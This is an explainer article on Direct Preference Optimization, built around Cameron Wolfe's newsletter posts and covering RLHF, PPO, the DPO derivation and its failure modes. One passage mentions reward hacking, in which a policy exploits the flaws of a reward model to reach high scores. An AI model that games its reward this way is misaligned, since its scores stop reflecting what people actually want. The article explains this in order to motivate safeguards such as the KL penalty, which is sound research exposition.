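# Cameron R. Wolfe on Direct Preference Optimization and offline preference tuning

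## Wolfe's posts and the training problem they start from

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that helped make ChatGPT a usable assistant. RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to push the language model toward responses with high scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single round of training on a fixed set of comparisons.

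Cameron R. Wolfe, a research scientist at Netflix with a doctorate in deep learning, has written a long public explanation of Direct Preference Optimization. In his newsletter, Deep (Learning) Focus, he explains topics in AI research to more than 51,000 subscribers, usually with derivations, code and quotations from papers. He synthesizes other people's research, so when he says that one method outperforms another, the evidence comes from the papers he cites, not from his own experiments.

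Wolfe's "Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)" is one of a run of explainers on preference training and reinforcement learning that he published in *Deep (Learning) Focus* in 2025. The run began with "Reward Models" on June 30, and the DPO post followed on July 28, with a subtitle about alignment "with limited hardware and minimal complexity". On September 8 he published "Online versus Offline RL for LLMs", subtitled "A deep dive into the online-offline performance gap in LLM alignment". Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training uses responses that the model generates as it learns. The archive then lists posts on three online algorithms: REINFORCE on September 29, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on October 27 and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on November 24.

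### Preference pairs and the reward model

Wolfe starts with the data. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. A human annotator or another language model acting as a judge can provide the label. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, Wolfe explains that data is collected in this form because it is very hard to specify an explicit score for the responses of a model with so many abilities, whereas choosing the better of two responses is fairly intuitive. Choosing also takes less work than writing a good response.

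Let $x$ stand for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response ("w" for winner), $y_l$ for the rejected response ("l" for loser), and $D$ for the whole dataset of such triples. To learn from $D$, a training method needs an assumption that connects the labels to some underlying quantity. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. Under this model every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the rewards determine how likely a judge is to prefer one response to the other. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of the teaching material for Nathan Lambert's textbook on the subject, gives a formula that simplifies to

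$$\Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The right-hand side applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, to the difference between the two rewards. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when the chosen response is ahead by 1, and about 0.88 when it is ahead by 2. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding 10 to both rewards leaves it unchanged. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a given prompt, and the derivation of DPO relies on this property.

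Bradley-Terry is a simplification, and Wolfe mentions another option, the Plackett-Luce model, which covers rankings of several responses. The RLHF Book is more critical of the idea that one number can represent a preference at all, because people's preferences drift while they are labeling, depend on context and framing, and can be intransitive. A judge with intransitive preferences might favor response A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no assignment of rewards can match all three preferences.

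A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces one score for a prompt and a response. If $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights and $r_\phi$ for the scores it produces, then training consists of choosing $\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. In practice this means minimizing the negative log-likelihood:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

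The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the preference pairs in $D$. When the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. When it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the pair adds about 2.13, so the pairs it ranks wrongly have the most influence on training. Although the training data come in pairs, the finished model scores one response at a time. Reinforcement learning needs these individual scores because the language model will produce new responses that no annotator has compared with others.

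### The objective of RLHF

Wolfe divides the training of a modern language model into roughly four parts. Pretraining on internet text gives the model its knowledge. Supervised finetuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate a smaller set of good responses, and RLHF aligns it with human preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards improves its reasoning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

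RLHF itself has three steps in the DPO post: collect a preference dataset, train a reward model on it, and finetune the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward. (In the GRPO post Wolfe counts differently. He follows OpenAI's InstructGPT and makes SFT the first of the three steps, but the procedure is the same.)

The language model in the last step is the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A second, frozen model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as an anchor; usually it is the model as SFT left it. The objective of RLHF is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from that anchor:

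$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average runs over prompts, and the inner one over responses that the policy itself generates. The reward $r$ is in practice the reward model's score $r_\phi$. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty: a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference policy in pursuit of reward, and a large one holds it close. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

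$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This makes the penalty easy to estimate. The training program samples a response from the current policy, adds up its tokens' log-probabilities under each model, and subtracts the reference policy's sum from the current policy's. If a response has a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −25 under the reference policy, the difference is 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty reduces the reward by 0.5. The order of the two distributions matters because the average is taken over the policy's own responses. The penalty is largest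 where the policy strongly favors responses to which the reference policy gives little probability.

Wolfe explains that the penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting too far from the original model. One danger of drift, described in his GRPO post, is reward hacking. A reward model only approximates human preferences, so a policy that trains against it for long enough may reach high scores by exploiting its flaws. The penalty predates large language models. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which writes its weight as $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ instead of $\beta$, traces it to work on dialogue agents from 2017.

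### Why Wolfe finds PPO hard

PPO has been the standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. It generates responses to a batch of prompts, scores them, and updates the policy several times, with a clipping rule that discourages large changes in any token's probability. It also needs a value function, or critic, which is an additional model that predicts at each token how much reward the rest of the response will bring. PPO subtracts this prediction from the actual reward to estimate how much better or worse the response was than expected, which makes the updates less noisy.

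Wolfe's first objection to PPO is its memory use, since it keeps four copies of the language model loaded: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same count. DPO keeps two copies, and REINFORCE, the older and simpler algorithm that Wolfe covered two months later, keeps three.

| Model in memory | PPO | REINFORCE | DPO |
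|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | in training | in training | in training |
| Reference policy | frozen | frozen | frozen |
| Reward model | frozen | frozen | none |
| Value function | in training | none | none |

A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 14 gigabytes. PPO typically keeps four models of this size in memory, which take 56 gigabytes, while DPO keeps two, which take 28. The actual difference is larger because each model being trained also needs memory for its gradients and optimizer state, and PPO trains two models while DPO trains one. Some PPO implementations use less memory by letting the value function share the policy's weights.

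Sampling during training also makes the process slow and hard to coordinate across many processors, because the policy has to generate new responses token by token before each round of updates and the reward model has to score them. DPO uses responses collected before training starts, so the program only has to compute how probable each one is under the policy and the reference model.

PPO also has many settings: the width of the clipping range, the number of updates per batch, the weight of the KL penalty, and a parameter that trades bias against noise in the estimates of how good each action was. Poor choices lead to worse models or unstable training. In an older post, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, Wolfe observes that many practitioners avoid reinforcement learning partly because they do not know it well.

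Some of these drawbacks are specific to PPO rather than common to all online training. In *REINFORCE*, Wolfe argues that PPO's components date from when researchers trained networks from scratch to control simulated robots or play Atari games. A pretrained language model starts from a much better position and can tolerate noisier updates. REINFORCE therefore drops the critic and compares each reward with an average of observed rewards. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out samples several responses per prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. In Hugging Face tests that Wolfe cites, it used 50 to 70% less memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast. He advises trying such algorithms before giving up on online training. His DPO post compares DPO's two model copies with the four used by PPO, the most computationally demanding of the online options.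 Compared with REINFORCE, DPO saves one frozen reward model and the work of sampling responses.

### What Wolfe claims for DPO

Wolfe's central claim is that DPO indirectly solves the same optimization problem as RLHF. He argues that a policy trained to match the preferences implied by the best possible solution to the RLHF objective is also optimal. From this he concludes that DPO yields a policy comparable in quality to one from RLHF.

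Wolfe says DPO does this without an explicit reward model or reinforcement learning. He stresses the word "explicit" because he thinks practitioners often misread the method as skipping reward modeling. In his account, DPO trains an implicit reward model throughout, computed from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to a response. The RLHF Book, which he quotes, likewise describes DPO as learning a reward model "at its core".

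DPO is also more stable than PPO and needs less memory and tuning. Wolfe shows how to run it in a few lines of code with TRL, Hugging Face's training library, and suggests a model with only 0.6 billion parameters for readers without large processors. He connects these lower requirements to his claim that DPO played a huge role in opening post-training research to people outside the top laboratories, citing the 2023 paper on Zephyr, a chat model that Lewis Tunstall and colleagues trained with DPO.

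Wolfe acknowledges at the end of the post that several studies have found that a performance gap can exist between offline methods such as DPO and online reinforcement learning, but adds that developers still use DPO heavily, often together with online algorithms. Earlier in the same post, he says that PPO-based RLHF tends to give the best results in large training runs. In a later overview of reinforcement learning, he says more firmly that studies "consistently show" a benefit from training on responses sampled from the current policy, especially when the initial policy rarely produces a good response. He adds that much of the benefit remains when developers refresh the training data only occasionally.

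The reservation is hard to reconcile with the central claim. If DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, either that equivalence depends on conditions that real training does not meet, or the persistent gap between them comes from something other than the objective, such as the responses in the dataset.

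## How DPO is derived from the RLHF objective

The claim that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy is derived in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues. Wolfe breaks the derivation into four steps. He solves the RLHF objective for its optimal policy, rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of that policy, substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, and then trains a policy to fit the observed preferences. The derivation uses only logarithms and one inequality.

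### Step one: solving for the optimal policy

The expected reward and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit inside a single average. The first three steps deal with one prompt at a time, so their formulas can shorten $\pi(y\mid x)$ to $\pi(y)$ and $r(x,y)$ to $r(y)$. For each prompt, the best policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

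Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The expression would then be a KL divergence, except that these products do not sum to 1 over all responses and so do not form a probability distribution. Dividing each product by their total solves the problem:

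$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The total $Z(x)$ is the partition function, a name borrowed from statistical mechanics. It depends on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$, but not on the policy in training or on any single response. With $\pi^*$ in place, the problem becomes

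$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$$

Training cannot change $\log Z(x)$, so the optimal policy is the one that minimizes the KL divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

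Take a prompt with only three possible responses and set $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.731 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.161 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.108 |

The fourth column sums to $Z(x) \approx 1.859$, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. Response A gains probability, while B and C lose it but keep their ratio of 3 to 2 because their rewards are equal. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.731 and a penalty of 0.111, for a net value of 0.620. Keeping the reference policy would get an expected reward of 0.5 with no penalty. Always answering A would get the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.693, for a net value of 0.307.

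Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to earlier work in reinforcement learning. It is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens.

### Steps two and three: removing the partition function

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

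The formula now recovers the reward from the optimal policy instead of finding the optimal policy from a reward. Its first term is the implicit reward. In the example, A has an implicit reward of $\log(0.731/0.5) \approx 0.380$, and B has $\log(0.161/0.3) \approx -0.620$. Adding $\log Z(x) \approx 0.620$ to each restores the original rewards of 1 and 0.

The partition function is still in the formula, but Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

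$$\Pr(y_w\succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The implicit rewards of A and B differ by exactly 1, just as the original rewards do. Either set gives a probability of $\sigma(1)\approx 0.731$ that a judge prefers A to B. (This matches A's optimal probability only because A's reference probability is one half.)

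### Step four: the DPO loss

Nobody knows $\pi^*$, but annotators' choices are evidence about the preferences it implies. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The implicit reward becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, or the log-ratio for short. The loss is

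$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the score $r_\phi$.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of $+1$, so it is about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference policy. The rejected response has a log-ratio of $-0.5$, so it is about 0.6 times as probable. The margin inside the sigmoid is $0.1\times(1+0.5) = 0.15$, and the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(0.15)\approx 0.621$. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference policy, so both log-ratios are initially zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$.

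The reference probabilities never change during training, so Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recommends computing them once and storing them, which cuts peak memory use by about half. Training then needs only one model in memory, instead of the two that Wolfe counts.

### Why a matching reward gives the optimal policy

The loss trains the policy to reproduce preferences, but the goal is a policy that writes good responses. Wolfe asks whether a model could have an accurate implicit reward and still generate poor text. He answers with a proof from the DPO paper. The proof starts from a definition: two rewards $r$ and $r'$ are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$.

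Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, because both responses in a pair gain the same $f(x)$, which cancels in the difference that Bradley-Terry uses.

They also lead to the same optimal policy. Under $r'$, every product $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ gains the factor $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. The sum $Z(x)$ gains the same factor, so it cancels:

$$\pi^*_{r'}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\exp(f(x)/\beta)}{\exp(f(x)/\beta)\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\exp(r(x,y')/\beta)} = \pi^*_r(y\mid x)$$

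The last step is to show that the implicit reward is equivalent to the reward in RLHF. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ changes it only by a function of the prompt. The result is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by the formula from step two, which is the form that DPO trains. Every reward therefore has an equivalent in that form, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it has only one. They assume that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

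If DPO training succeeds completely, the policy's implicit reward reproduces the true preference probabilities for every pair of responses. The implicit reward is then equivalent to the true reward, so the two have the same optimal policy. The optimal policy for the implicit reward is $\pi_\theta$ itself, because multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$ gives $\pi_\theta$. In the three-response example, the implicit rewards 0.380, −0.620 and −0.620 give the same probabilities as the rewards 1, 0 and 0.

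A finite dataset of preference pairs cannot guarantee complete success, and even an optimal policy may not be a good one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on a graph problem. Each prompt described a network of points, and a correct answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model could not generate any correct routes.

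This result is compatible with the proof, because the optimal policy only reweights the responses that the reference policy already produces. Suppose the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, correct answers have a reward 1 point higher than incorrect ones, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, but it still succeeds only once in about 45 million attempts. Wolfe's answer to his own question therefore holds only in a narrow sense, because a perfect implicit reward guarantees the best policy for a given reference policy and $\beta$, but doesn't guarantee good responses.

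### The reward model inside the policy

The derivation supports Wolfe's point, made to correct a common misconception, that DPO removes only the *separate* reward model. DPO trains with the standard reward-model loss on standard preference data, and the finished policy can score any response through its implicit reward. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the training library that Wolfe recommends reports the average implicit reward of chosen and rejected responses during training, and the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher.

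Wolfe adds that the only difference from traditional reward modeling is that the reward model is implicit. This correctly describes the loss, but the difference affects how well the reward model generalizes. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to reflect meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the response's specific tokens. Training that makes one wording more likely can make another wording of the same idea less likely, because the two compete for probability.

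Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses expressing agreement and four rejected ones expressing disagreement, then trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. The experiment is artificial, since a model can easily memorize the wording of eight fixed responses.

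The gap was smaller on UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of chat preferences, where the researchers compared six models with one to eight billion parameters. Explicit reward models were more accurate on the ordinary test set and remained more accurate when the responses were paraphrased or translated. Implicit reward models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were further from the training data.

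### What each update does

The gradient of the loss, which determines how each training step moves the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Wolfe identifies three parts of the gradient. The term with $y_w$ raises the chosen response's probability, and the term with $y_l$ lowers the rejected response's probability. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. In the earlier example, with a margin of 0.15, the weight is $\sigma(-0.15)\approx 0.46$. Swapping the two log-ratios would raise it to about 0.54. This difference grows as training proceeds. A margin of 3 in the right direction reduces the weight to 0.05, so the pair has almost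 no further influence.

(Wolfe refers readers to the DPO paper's appendix for the derivation of the gradient, but the appendix accidentally swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside the sigmoid. The main text of the paper and Lambert's lecture have them in the right order.)

Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight. This method, called unlikelihood training, raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. When they asked the resulting model to summarize Reddit posts, it produced a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless, which they attributed to lowering the likelihood of rejected responses without constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight a model can keep reducing the loss by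 making rejected responses less likely, even after its output has become incoherent.

Wolfe concludes that the weighting term "completely transforms" the approach. The comparison supports him, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from focusing on wrongly ranked pairs and how much from limiting drift. The reference policy is frozen, so it contributes nothing to $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ and enters the gradient only through the weight. Removing the weight therefore also removes the anchor to the reference policy.

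DPO doesn't always make the chosen response more likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of $-1$ for the chosen response and $-2.5$ for the rejected one give the same loss of 0.621 as $+1$ and $-0.5$, although in the first case the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training. This happens often in practice. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically widens the gap by suppressing rejected responses rather than by promoting chosen ones.

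In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this effect likelihood displacement and show that it can be harmful. In one experiment, they trained a small model to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowered that of "No". In a more realistic test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to prefer refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because many of the preference pairs contained two similar refusals. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar responses largely prevented this drop.

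### Choosing the reference policy and β

The DPO paper describes a procedure in which the reference policy generates both responses in each pair and annotators then compare them. Many practitioners instead download a dataset such as UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. The reference policy may then give very low probability to the responses for which it serves as the baseline. Wolfe repeats the paper's advice to run SFT on the chosen responses first, then use the resulting model as both the reference policy and the starting point for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their dialogue experiment, where they had no suitable SFT model. Thinking Machines, an AI company, also recommends a light round of SFT in its DPO guide. This only partly solves the problem, because the SFT step trains the reference policy on the chosen responses but not on the rejected ones.

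The remaining choice is $\beta$. Lower values let the policy move further from the reference policy to fit the preferences. Wolfe's post originally said that higher values produce more aggressive updates, but he corrected it after a reader pointed out the mistake in the comments. The mistake is easy to make because $\beta$ multiplies the whole gradient and so appears to enlarge each step. But $\beta$ also determines how far the policy must move before the updates shrink. To reach a margin of 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence in the chosen response, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 when $\beta = 0.1$ but by only 4 when $\beta = 0.5$.

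The three-response example shows the same effect on the optimal policy. With $\beta = 10$, response A's optimal probability is 0.525, barely above its reference probability of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, its optimal probability is above 0.9999.

Wolfe suggests a value of $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and notes that 0.1 is a popular choice. It is also the default in Hugging Face's library. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 in most experiments and 0.5 for summarization, without much tuning. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a more systematic test on two seven-billion-parameter models. Lowering $\beta$ generally improved their scores on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat quality, until the constraint became too weak. The best value depends on the model and the data, as Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, so 0.1 is a starting point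 for tuning. He adds that DPO caught on only after practitioners found that it needs surprisingly low learning rates, which make each update to the weights small.

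## What the derivation assumes, and how IPO, KTO and ORPO change it

Wolfe writes that a policy trained to match the optimal preference distribution is "guaranteed to be optimal". The proof shows this only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data determine preferences among all the relevant responses, and the policy can represent the solution. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and gaps in the data cause the most serious problems.

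### Preferences that do not fit, and policies that cannot

Bradley-Terry cannot represent intransitive preferences. If judges prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.75, the best-fitting rewards are all equal. The reference policy is then optimal, so ideal training would leave it unchanged. RLHF fails in the same way because its reward model uses the same Bradley-Terry loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy even when Bradley-Terry is wrong, provided that some set of finite rewards minimizes the loss. Violating Bradley-Terry therefore weakens Wolfe's claim that the policy is optimal more than his claim that it matches RLHF.

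Finite rewards are harder to guarantee. If every judge prefers one response to another, Bradley-Terry can fit that preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however large the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is. Small datasets create the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first response but the dataset contains only one label for the pair, the observed preference rate is either 0% or 100%.

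Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected by this in practice. Developers regularize the reward model, so its scores stay moderate and the KL penalty still works. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can reduce the problem by stopping training early.

RLHF and DPO would both find the optimal policy if the network could represent it, but otherwise they can arrive at different approximations. RLHF minimizes the policy's KL divergence from the optimum, measured on the policy's own responses, while DPO finds the policy that best predicts the labels in the dataset.

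### A response that the data leave out

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show how DPO can fail with only three responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained policy's probabilities for these two. Their reference probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves

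$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{a}{b}\right) = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The third response does not appear in the formula. The loss approaches zero as $b$ approaches zero, wherever the rest of the probability goes. With $\beta = 1$:

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
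| Mostly the chosen response | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Mostly the unseen response | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.010 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although it usually gives an answer that nobody has evaluated. The RLHF objective rules it out because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy can produce a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy PPO can find by perfectly optimizing a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss.

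A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the penalty would be large but finite. Suppose the reference policy gave the third response a probability of one in a million. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF would make it nine times as likely as the first response only if the reward model scored it about 15 points higher.

The example also shows a possible result of DPO rather than its usual one. If each response had its own adjustable score, the gradient would raise the first score, lower the second and leave the third alone, so probability would not shift heavily to the third response. But responses in a neural network share weights, so an update for one can change the probability of another. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised one response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was not in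 the data. The reward model also overrated some responses missing from the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting the errors.

### Safety and code experiments

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer response otherwise. They started from a version already trained on Alpaca, a different dataset of instructions and answers, so its responses differed from those in the preference data.

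| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

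The extra SFT closed only part of the gap, but it supports the advice, which Wolfe repeats, to train on the chosen responses first. Filtering changed which preferences the model learned as well as how noisy the labels were. All the labels based on helpfulness came from pairs of two safe responses, so removing those pairs made the model less helpful. Iterative DPO, in which the current model generated new responses and a reward model labeled them, matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness.

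The gap was wider in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none and produced meaningless code, and after iterative DPO it solved 3.2%. PPO had an advantage here because it could use the results of running each program as its reward, instead of a learned reward model. The difference was modest in ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

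These results also support Wolfe's complaint that PPO is complex. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. The rate rose to 44.4% only after the researchers normalized the estimates of how good each response was, used much larger batches and slowly updated the reference policy toward the trained one.

### Why offline methods need broader coverage

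Xu and colleagues' example depends on a label that implies an infinite reward difference. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even when true rewards are bounded and the implicit reward is almost exactly right on the reference policy's responses.

Suppose again that the reference policy gives zero probability to the third response, and set $\beta = 0.1$. If the implicit rewards of the first two responses are both 0.01 too low, the policy still predicts the preference between them perfectly. But their log-ratios are 0.1 too low, so each response has only $e^{-0.1}\approx 90.5\%$ of the probability it should have. The missing 9.5% must go to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

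Song and colleagues express the requirement as coverage. Global coverage means that for some number $C$, no policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \quad\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every response } y$$

A policy can put all its probability on one response, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall from the best possible objective value is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward. For the $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, $C$ must be at least $10^{470}$, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

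RLHF needs only local coverage, which applies the same limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy's divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. Developers can enforce such a range by clipping or normalizing the scores. The two methods differ because RLHF measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, so drifting toward a strange answer raises the penalty once the policy starts to produce it, while DPO's constraint acts only through the responses in its dataset.

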